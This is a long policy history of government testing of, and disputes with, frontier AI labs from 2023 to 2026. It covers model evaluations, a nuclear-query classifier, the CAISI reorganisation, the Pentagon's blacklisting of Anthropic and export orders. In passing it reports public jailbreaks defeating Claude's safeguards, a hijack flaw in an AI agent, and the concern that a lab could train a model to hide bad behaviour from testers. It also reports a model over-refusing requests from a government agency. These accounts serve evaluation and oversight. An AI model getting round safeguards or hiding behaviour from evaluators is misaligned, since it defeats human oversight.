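In May 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to promise his government early access to their models. His officials then asked for the models' weights, but the labs refused, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The labs feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would demand the same. The British dropped the request when they realised they could do the tests they wanted by sending questions to a model on the company's own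 computers.

A lab that could watch the tests might train its model to hide bad behaviour from the testers, so the labs agreed not to keep logs of the tests. The testers agreed not to type in anything classified. They could still find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus by asking about a harmless one, since making either takes many of the same laboratory skills.

British officials came to think that staying on good terms with the labs mattered more than getting everything they wanted. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, told TIME that this was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". The American AISI also relied on voluntary cooperation, but it had an advantage because the labs were American companies and Congress could one day pass a law governing them.

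### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British institutes first tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, 2024, and then OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. They gave each lab their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it for Claude and 13 days after it for o1.

The institutes tested both models' abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which are supposed to make it refuse harmful requests. Specialists from the NSA and three other federal bodies helped AISI test o1.

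Some tests consisted of multiple-choice questions. In others, the testers set up the model as an agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal. Their software sent the model a task description and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model finished the task or reached the step limit.

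AISI's main hacking test used 40 challenges from public competitions, in which the model had to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. In the o1 test, each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and AISI counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt worked. This is a generous way to score. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts:

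1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

o1 solved 45% of the challenges when allowed repeated attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 35%. The higher score is probably closer to the actual danger, because a real hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and try again.

The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The institutes compared each model with several that were already on sale:

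| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best rival in that test | o1 | Best rival in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

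Neither model was far ahead of what customers could already buy. The largest advance in hacking was o1's ten-point lead on the public challenges. The results on individual challenges are stronger evidence of that lead than the overall scores, which each had a standard error of about eight points because there were only 40 challenges. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that o1 solved every challenge that any rival solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no rival solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

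Some of the British scores were less stable. The upgraded Claude solved 36% of the apprentice-level tasks in the first round and 46% a few weeks later, when the institutes compared it with o1. There were only 13 such tasks, so solving one more would add almost eight points. The technical report gives two figures for o1 on these tasks, 46% in its introduction and 36% in its detailed results. An official who relied on a single number could easily have been wrong about which model was better at hacking.

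In biology, AISI tested Claude on a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables, but it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when AISI gave it software for working with those sequences. The questions measure some of the skills a person would need to make a weapon, but they don't test whether a model can help someone make one. The British institute did not publish its biology results, so officials may have learned more than the public did.

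The clearest finding was that Claude's safeguards could be bypassed. AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and most of them worked. The British institute also routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic received these findings before the release and went ahead, as the agreements allowed. That was probably reasonable, because the model was only slightly more capable than others on sale, and the institutes noted that other companies' safeguards were weak too. But the agreements would also have allowed Anthropic to release a dangerous model.

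In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had tested it for "a limited period" and did not say how many days. They also spent much less on computing than it would have cost to hire a person for the same work, so spending more might have brought out greater abilities.

The institutes had more trouble with o1. OpenAI gave them an early version that often made mistakes when using software tools and formatting its answers, so they had to build workarounds. It also lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned to add. The British institute said it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available. Only two of the institute's 47 tasks required expert skills, and none required the skills of a government's hackers.

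### A filter for nuclear secrets

In April 2024, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Energy Department, began examining what Claude knew about nuclear weapons. This was six months before Biden ordered the department to set up classified tests of AI models for nuclear risks. NNSA staff questioned the Claude models in a secure environment for about a year.

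NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a person trying to develop a nuclear weapon from one asking about reactors, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff and tell them what to look for without revealing how a warhead works.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email, and announced it in August 2025. Testing it was awkward because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic therefore wrote artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA, and NNSA checked that the classifier had labelled them correctly. There were more than 300 of these prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

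The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right about 96.2% of the whole set. These figures imply that most of the test prompts were harmful. The only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts, so the harmful share was:

3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

A set of about 300 prompts would then have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80.

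Such a small error rate matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear subjects is harmless. If 100,000 people asked and ten of them wanted to make a weapon, a false-alarm rate of 3% would mean that the classifier flagged about 3,000 harmless people along with nine or ten dangerous ones, and somebody would have to tell them apart.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic began using it on some of Claude's real conversations. News from the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately asking Claude dangerous questions and did not know the classifier was running. That is encouraging, but nobody can know how many real attempts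 the classifier missed.

The classifier supports the officials' hope for cooperation better than any other voluntary project in this period. NNSA knew how to recognise a dangerous question and Anthropic could see the questions, so neither could have built the classifier alone. Anthropic offered to share its approach with other labs, which were not required to adopt it. The two partners were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

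### From AISI to CAISI

Trump left AISI in place when he revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. A month later, his administration was reportedly about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) wrote that AISI seemed "effectively done for".

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he was turning the AI Safety Institute (AISI) into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". AISI had no power to regulate or censor anyone, so the complaint described his objections to Biden's policy in general better than it described the institute's work.

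CAISI continued much of that work. It remained inside NIST, was still the labs' main contact in government, and still relied on voluntary agreements and unclassified tests. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. He did not mention the social harms, such as harassment and impersonation, that Biden had included in AISI's guidance. CAISI also got two jobs that suited the new administration: opposing what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and checking foreign AI systems for hidden flaws and political influence.

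CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on September 30, 2025, and reported "shortcomings and risks". Senator Budd (2026) cited it in a letter urging the government to strengthen its ability to evaluate frontier AI. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model weights, so CAISI could test the models for as long as it liked without the company's permission. It had to negotiate for time with the leading American models.

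The American labs still cooperated, and the tests became more useful to them. CAISI and the British institute tested several versions of the filters that Anthropic used to stop jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic reported that they found a range of weaknesses before and after release, which helped it strengthen the filters. CAISI also found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product that can use a web browser for its user. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take control of the agent during a session and impersonate the user. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

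These results are more impressive than the 2024 scores because they led to specific repairs. They also show that voluntary testing works best when acting on the findings helps the company commercially. A company that wants customers to trust its agent has good reason to fix a security hole that government experts found at no charge. It has much less reason to welcome advice that would delay a profitable product for three months, and no published test from 2024 or 2025 put a lab in that position.

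CAISI could also draw on experts from other agencies through a task force that AISI had set up in November 2024. Its members came from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The task force continued to expand under CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. It partly addressed the objection that the people who could test a model did not know enough about weapons, although the specialists still had other jobs.

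### The AI Action Plan and CAISI's budget

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI a larger role. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, grouped CAISI's tasks into four areas: bringing AI experts into government, developing tests and standards, continuously monitoring American and foreign models, and sharing its findings with industry and other agencies. IFP noted that the plan recommended these actions but did not legally require them. The plan also did not require the labs to hand over their models.

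CAISI had very little money for this. It received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP put its annual funding at about $15 million by including a loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP estimated that CAISI needed $26 million a year to do its tasks at a minimal level and $84 million to do them all fully.

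The biggest technology companies planned to spend roughly $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, about 20,000 times CAISI's budget of about $15 million. Pay is a better comparison, because testing a model costs far less than building the data centres to train and run it. IFP assumed that a technical expert would earn $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, and cost about $350,000 including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's entire budget would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers. Leading labs offered experienced researchers several times that salary.

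At a House hearing in 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested that they join the government for "tours of duty". This might bring in good people, but an agency whose testers leave after two years has to keep rebuilding its knowledge, and some testers will expect to work later for the companies they are testing.

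Britain built a stronger testing institute than the United States without owning an AI lab. TIME put the British institute's budget at around ten times AISI's in January 2025, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at almost six times CAISI's in 2026, with more than three times the staff. The British institute had also hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. IFP calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain. Congress could have paid for a much stronger CAISI, so the fact that private companies led AI development does not explain why CAISI was so small.

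### How much the labs still decided

The labs chose how long testers had. CAISI got one week with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days for trying to break its safeguards. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that the blogger miclchen compiled with the help of an AI model. The list also quotes a European code of practice from July 2025, which suggests at least 20 business days for most such tests.

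A short test favours the lab because it can confirm a serious danger but can't rule one out. Testers who find nothing in a week may have run out of time, while hackers and hobbyists have months to work on the model after its release.

The labs also decided whether to take part. During 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier labs with announced agreements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit its new instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Commerce Department removed details of the three new agreements from its website in May 2026 without explanation, Transformer reported.

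In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It had given the institute an earlier Mythos model in April, so this may have been a single decision and not a new policy. Either way, British officials could not have stopped the release.

By the end of 2025, American officials knew reasonably well what some finished models could do, usually shortly before the public found out. They had evidence that safeguards were easy to break in 2024, and they had helped strengthen some in 2025. They knew much less about what the labs would train next, how the labs used unreleased models internally, or how well they guarded the weights. Biden's reporting duty would have covered much of this.

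### The labs start working for the Pentagon

The armed forces needed a different kind of access because they wanted to use the models every day. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules banned "military and warfare" uses. The labs became much keener on defence work later that year. In November 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors. The same week, Anthropic joined the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on a network approved for secret information. In December, OpenAI partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

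Anthropic's partnerships with Palantir and Amazon avoided some of the delays in government purchasing. Both companies already had secure systems that agencies had approved, so Anthropic did not have to build its own. But the partnerships also put another company between the government and the lab, and made agencies more dependent on private suppliers.

The Pentagon then began to deal with the labs directly. In June 2025 it gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million, though it committed only about $2 million at the outset. On July 14 it announced contracts with the same limit for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies would develop prototypes for combat and office work, especially agents that could carry out several steps of a task by themselves.

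With four suppliers, the Pentagon could compare models and was less likely to depend on one company. But it was a minor customer. OpenAI said in June 2025 that its revenue was running at $10 billion a year, so even the full $200 million would have been about 2% of a year's revenue. In 1962, by contrast, the government bought every integrated circuit on the market and could ask manufacturers for what it wanted. The AI labs could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, although the prestige and the promise of larger contracts gave them a reason to keep it.

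The contracts did not depend on CAISI's tests. The Pentagon announced the xAI contract six days after the company's Grok chatbot posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, and CAISI had no announced agreement to test xAI's models at the time. Agencies could still examine Grok before using it for a particular mission. But the Pentagon could have made pre-release testing a condition of the contracts, which would have given the government more influence than asking companies to agree to it voluntarily.

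### Slow adoption

In August 2025, a few weeks after the Pentagon announced the contracts, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the government was still "behind the curve" in using AI. He said this was because government had always been slow to take up new technology, the national security agencies faced legal problems, and the tools were difficult to run on classified computers. He expected some agencies to move much faster than others.

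Sullivan thought this harmed policy as well as efficiency, because officials could not govern AI effectively if they did not use it well themselves. He worried most that the Pentagon's bureaucracy, Congress and the large traditional defence contractors would prevent the US armed forces from adopting AI quickly. He believed China's armed forces were better placed to do so, but offered no evidence of how quickly they were moving.

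None of the obstacles Sullivan named came from a lab refusing to sell. As a former official, he had some reason to present slow adoption as an old problem that no single administration could solve. But his account is good evidence about state capacity, because he was admitting a weakness in an organisation he had helped to run. He had also spent his last months in office trying to fix that weakness through the memorandum.

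In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT or Claude for a dollar for the first year, and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. The AI Action Plan had just recommended giving frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit from them. In December the Pentagon launched a website called GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini, for its roughly three million military and civilian staff. This was a large improvement on officials running queries at home, but having access did not necessarily change how staff worked. It also did not solve the harder problem of providing AI on classified networks.

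In spring 2026, weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected users, the federal agency that helps defend power grids and water systems from hackers still did not have it, according to IFP, although some other agencies did.

Agencies also had to accept limits on how they used the models they bought. In June 2024 Anthropic loosened its rules so that selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on uses such as designing weapons and spreading disinformation. The labs sold access to a service and could attach conditions to its use, unlike an ordinary supplier of rifles or lorries. The Pentagon accepted such conditions in 2025 and tried to remove them from its contract with Anthropic in 2026.

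## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In the autumn of 2025, Pentagon officials discussed adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil website. They told Anthropic it would first have to drop all its limits on military use and make Claude available to the armed forces and their contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks a target without a person's decision.

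Both limits had always been in the Pentagon's terms, which allowed much else, including offensive hacking. With these limits in force, officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. Judge Rita Lin recounted this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed.

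### From negotiation to blacklist

From December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research. Amodei defended the limit on autonomous warfare because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for it and a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance because, he argued, AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to deal with. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers. With a model, an agency could use such records to follow millions of people, rather than the few an analyst can follow.

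On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Michael later wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that he had no objection to the use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

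On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

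These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without. Hegseth never tried to carry out the second, which would also have raised a legal question that no court has answered, whether the president can use the act to make a company remove limits from an AI service.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and went further than Trump, writing that no company doing business with the armed forces could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

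Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a letter about it the next day. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### What rival labs accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. His January order covered all AI contracts, so a lab that signed one afterward presumably had to accept lawful use as the standard. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon.

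OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a staff memo that The Information published, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI.

A lab can limit military use of its model by contract or by training the model to refuse some requests. Anthropic's two limits were contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it had to trust officials to comply. A rival that agrees by contract to every lawful use but trains its model to refuse some requests may keep more practical control than Anthropic had.

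A group of employees from the rival labs OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

### Two laws with the same label

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 because it feared that a global supply chain exposed the Pentagon to attack. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

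| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage an information technology product, add malicious functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the government can bar | Supplying technology for the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Contracts with the agency, and subcontracts for the agency's work |
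| Warning to the supplier | The law requires notice to Congress, not the usual advance hearing for the supplier | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Under both laws, the secretary must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

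Lin found nothing in section 3252 that would let Hegseth bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic, and the powers in section 4713 apply to work for the agency. A contractor that had to remove Claude from a missile programme could therefore still use it to write advertisements. That is a much smaller penalty than the one Hegseth announced on social media.

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for the company on nearly all its claims.

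To prove unconstitutional retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government did not dispute the second point. Lin relied largely on officials' own words to judge motive. In the four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

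The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had quietly refused the clause. Lin noted that the government had also told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, accepting the clause would not have protected the company. She added that the Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

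The government has a reasonable answer on timing, because Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public statement, and tied it to the contract clause. But Amodei had been writing and giving interviews about the subject since January. Anthropic's refusal can explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but it does not explain why Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing unrelated business with the company.

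Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that the government had denied the company a fair hearing. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as MeriTalk noted. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

### Can a developer be a risk to its own product?

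The D.C. Circuit appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, and on April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, Jones Walker reported.

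Once Anthropic delivers Claude to the Pentagon or a contractor, it apparently cannot change the model or shut it down. The model stays the same until somebody replaces it with a newly trained version, which the Pentagon's own testers and outside cloud companies examine before the Pentagon uses it. Lin treated these facts as nearly decisive, and the government had conceded to her that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

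On September 25 the D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the designation by two votes to one. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned in roughly these steps:

1. The 2018 law covers a risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny the user some function. It does not require a bad motive.
2. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these restrictions had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for.
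3. The Pentagon cannot keep using the same version forever, so it will need new ones, and Anthropic decides how to train them.
4. A dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

The Pentagon could therefore treat Anthropic's influence over its own model as a security risk. Katsas accepted that the company probably had "noble intentions", but wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

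His third step is a good answer to Lin's point about finished models. A buyer that can test today's version still doesn't know what the next one will refuse. But the Pentagon can also test the next version before switching to it. It would probably notice if the new model refused ordinary military work, although it might miss a refusal the developer had hidden.

There is less evidence for the second step. In one 2025 incident, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version made for national security users, and Lin found that government customers had only praised its performance.

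The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's campaigning on AI safety, but thought the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. It held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later had a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which defines risk more narrowly.

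Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that Congress had listed "manipulate" with words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly states and enforces its limits. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, any of these labs could be a supply-chain risk, and the secretary could choose which to exclude. He would still need a written finding of necessity, but the judges let Hegseth make "a clean break" with Anthropic without examining each use of Claude. The technology trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) likewise objected that the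 ruling widened the definition of risk and left contractors uncertain.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

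The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with the government and those contractors.

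Congress could settle part of the dispute. In July a defence bill contained language that would stop officials from designating an American company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Who should decide what is acceptable?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, while Amodei holds no elected office. The armed forces also need equipment that works when they need it, and a commander under attack could not wait for a company to decide. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

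Thayer (2026) objected to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, which were mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

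If that is true, the two limits would hardly have constrained the Pentagon, but it objected to the principle of a supplier setting them. If it accepted these limits, the next supplier might ask for more. Anthropic could reply that promises about current plans do not bind a future secretary. Government lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and they may interpret old laws in ways that Congress never considered.

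Anthropic also argues that a supplier knows its product's weaknesses and may refuse to sell it for uses that it thinks are wrong or that the product would handle badly. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer undercuts Hegseth's charge that the company wanted a veto over military operations, since the Pentagon could have used another company's model for any operation.

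The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and Anthropic accepted that the government may buy elsewhere. They disagree about what a company should lose beyond the contract when it refuses. Any company that refuses a customer's terms can ordinarily expect to lose the contract. Hegseth also threatened Anthropic's trade with everyone who sells to the armed forces, using the state's power in a way that no private customer could.

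This answer is less reassuring if only one lab has something the government badly needs. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, a month after the designation, and soon extended access to some government partners. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that by May, government lawyers were defending the designation in court while other officials were trying to adopt the new model. If no rival could match such a model, its maker's refusal could come close to the veto that Hegseth feared.

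Some veterans of Biden's White House who had worried about the AI labs' power helped Anthropic defend itself against the government. Joshua Geltzer, formerly the National Security Council's top lawyer, worked on the company's appeal, though he was arguing for a client, so his work doesn't prove his own opinion. Saif Khan, one of Buchanan's early colleagues there, joined several think tanks and writers in a brief supporting Anthropic. A group of former senior national security officials and, separately, Leon Panetta, a defence secretary under Obama, also joined briefs supporting the company.

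### Access and steering after the break

The Pentagon had unusually good access to Claude. It could run the model on its own systems, test each version and keep its questions private. It gave up that access in a dispute over two uses of the model that it said it did not want. The Pentagon had no say in how Anthropic trained the next version, and the appeals court majority treated that as a reason to exclude the company.

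The dispute also shows that the government had more power to steer a lab than its spending suggested. Anthropic's 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but the company feared that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. Many large companies sell to the armed forces, so threatening those companies can damage a lab far more than cancelling its contract.

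Yet Anthropic kept both limits. This kind of pressure can hurt a lab and frighten its competitors, but punishing the people who know how to train a frontier model does not enable the government to train one itself.

Biden's officials had hoped that government steering would make the labs' models safer and better protected. Hegseth used it to try to remove Anthropic's restrictions. The break also disrupted other work. In early March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its filter for dangerous nuclear questions, sent the company stop-work orders.

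## Export orders and new oversight bodies, June to December 2026

While Anthropic was fighting its supply-chain designation in court, the Commerce Department acted against the company under a different law. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that it now needed a licence to provide its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer.

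Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, refuses many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

Lutnick's wording, published in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), covered "any destination worldwide," foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. An online service can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but not the customer's nationality. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and that the order took effect at once, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone.

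### Why the government acted

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. But the immediate cause was a discovery at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also rents computers to it. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, and Lutnick's letter followed about 24 hours later. Martijn Rasser gives this sequence in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), an essay on the security website War on the Rocks.

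David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, that the company had refused, and that the government had reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort. He argued that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety and that the flaw could help somebody operate a cyber weapon. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

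Anthropic thought the danger was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the concern. Anthropic had let the American and British governments test Fable's safeguards before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the American government had approved the launch.

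Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and reported that several less capable ones found the same flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If this is right, the order did not deny China anything Amazon had demonstrated, because a Chinese company already had it.

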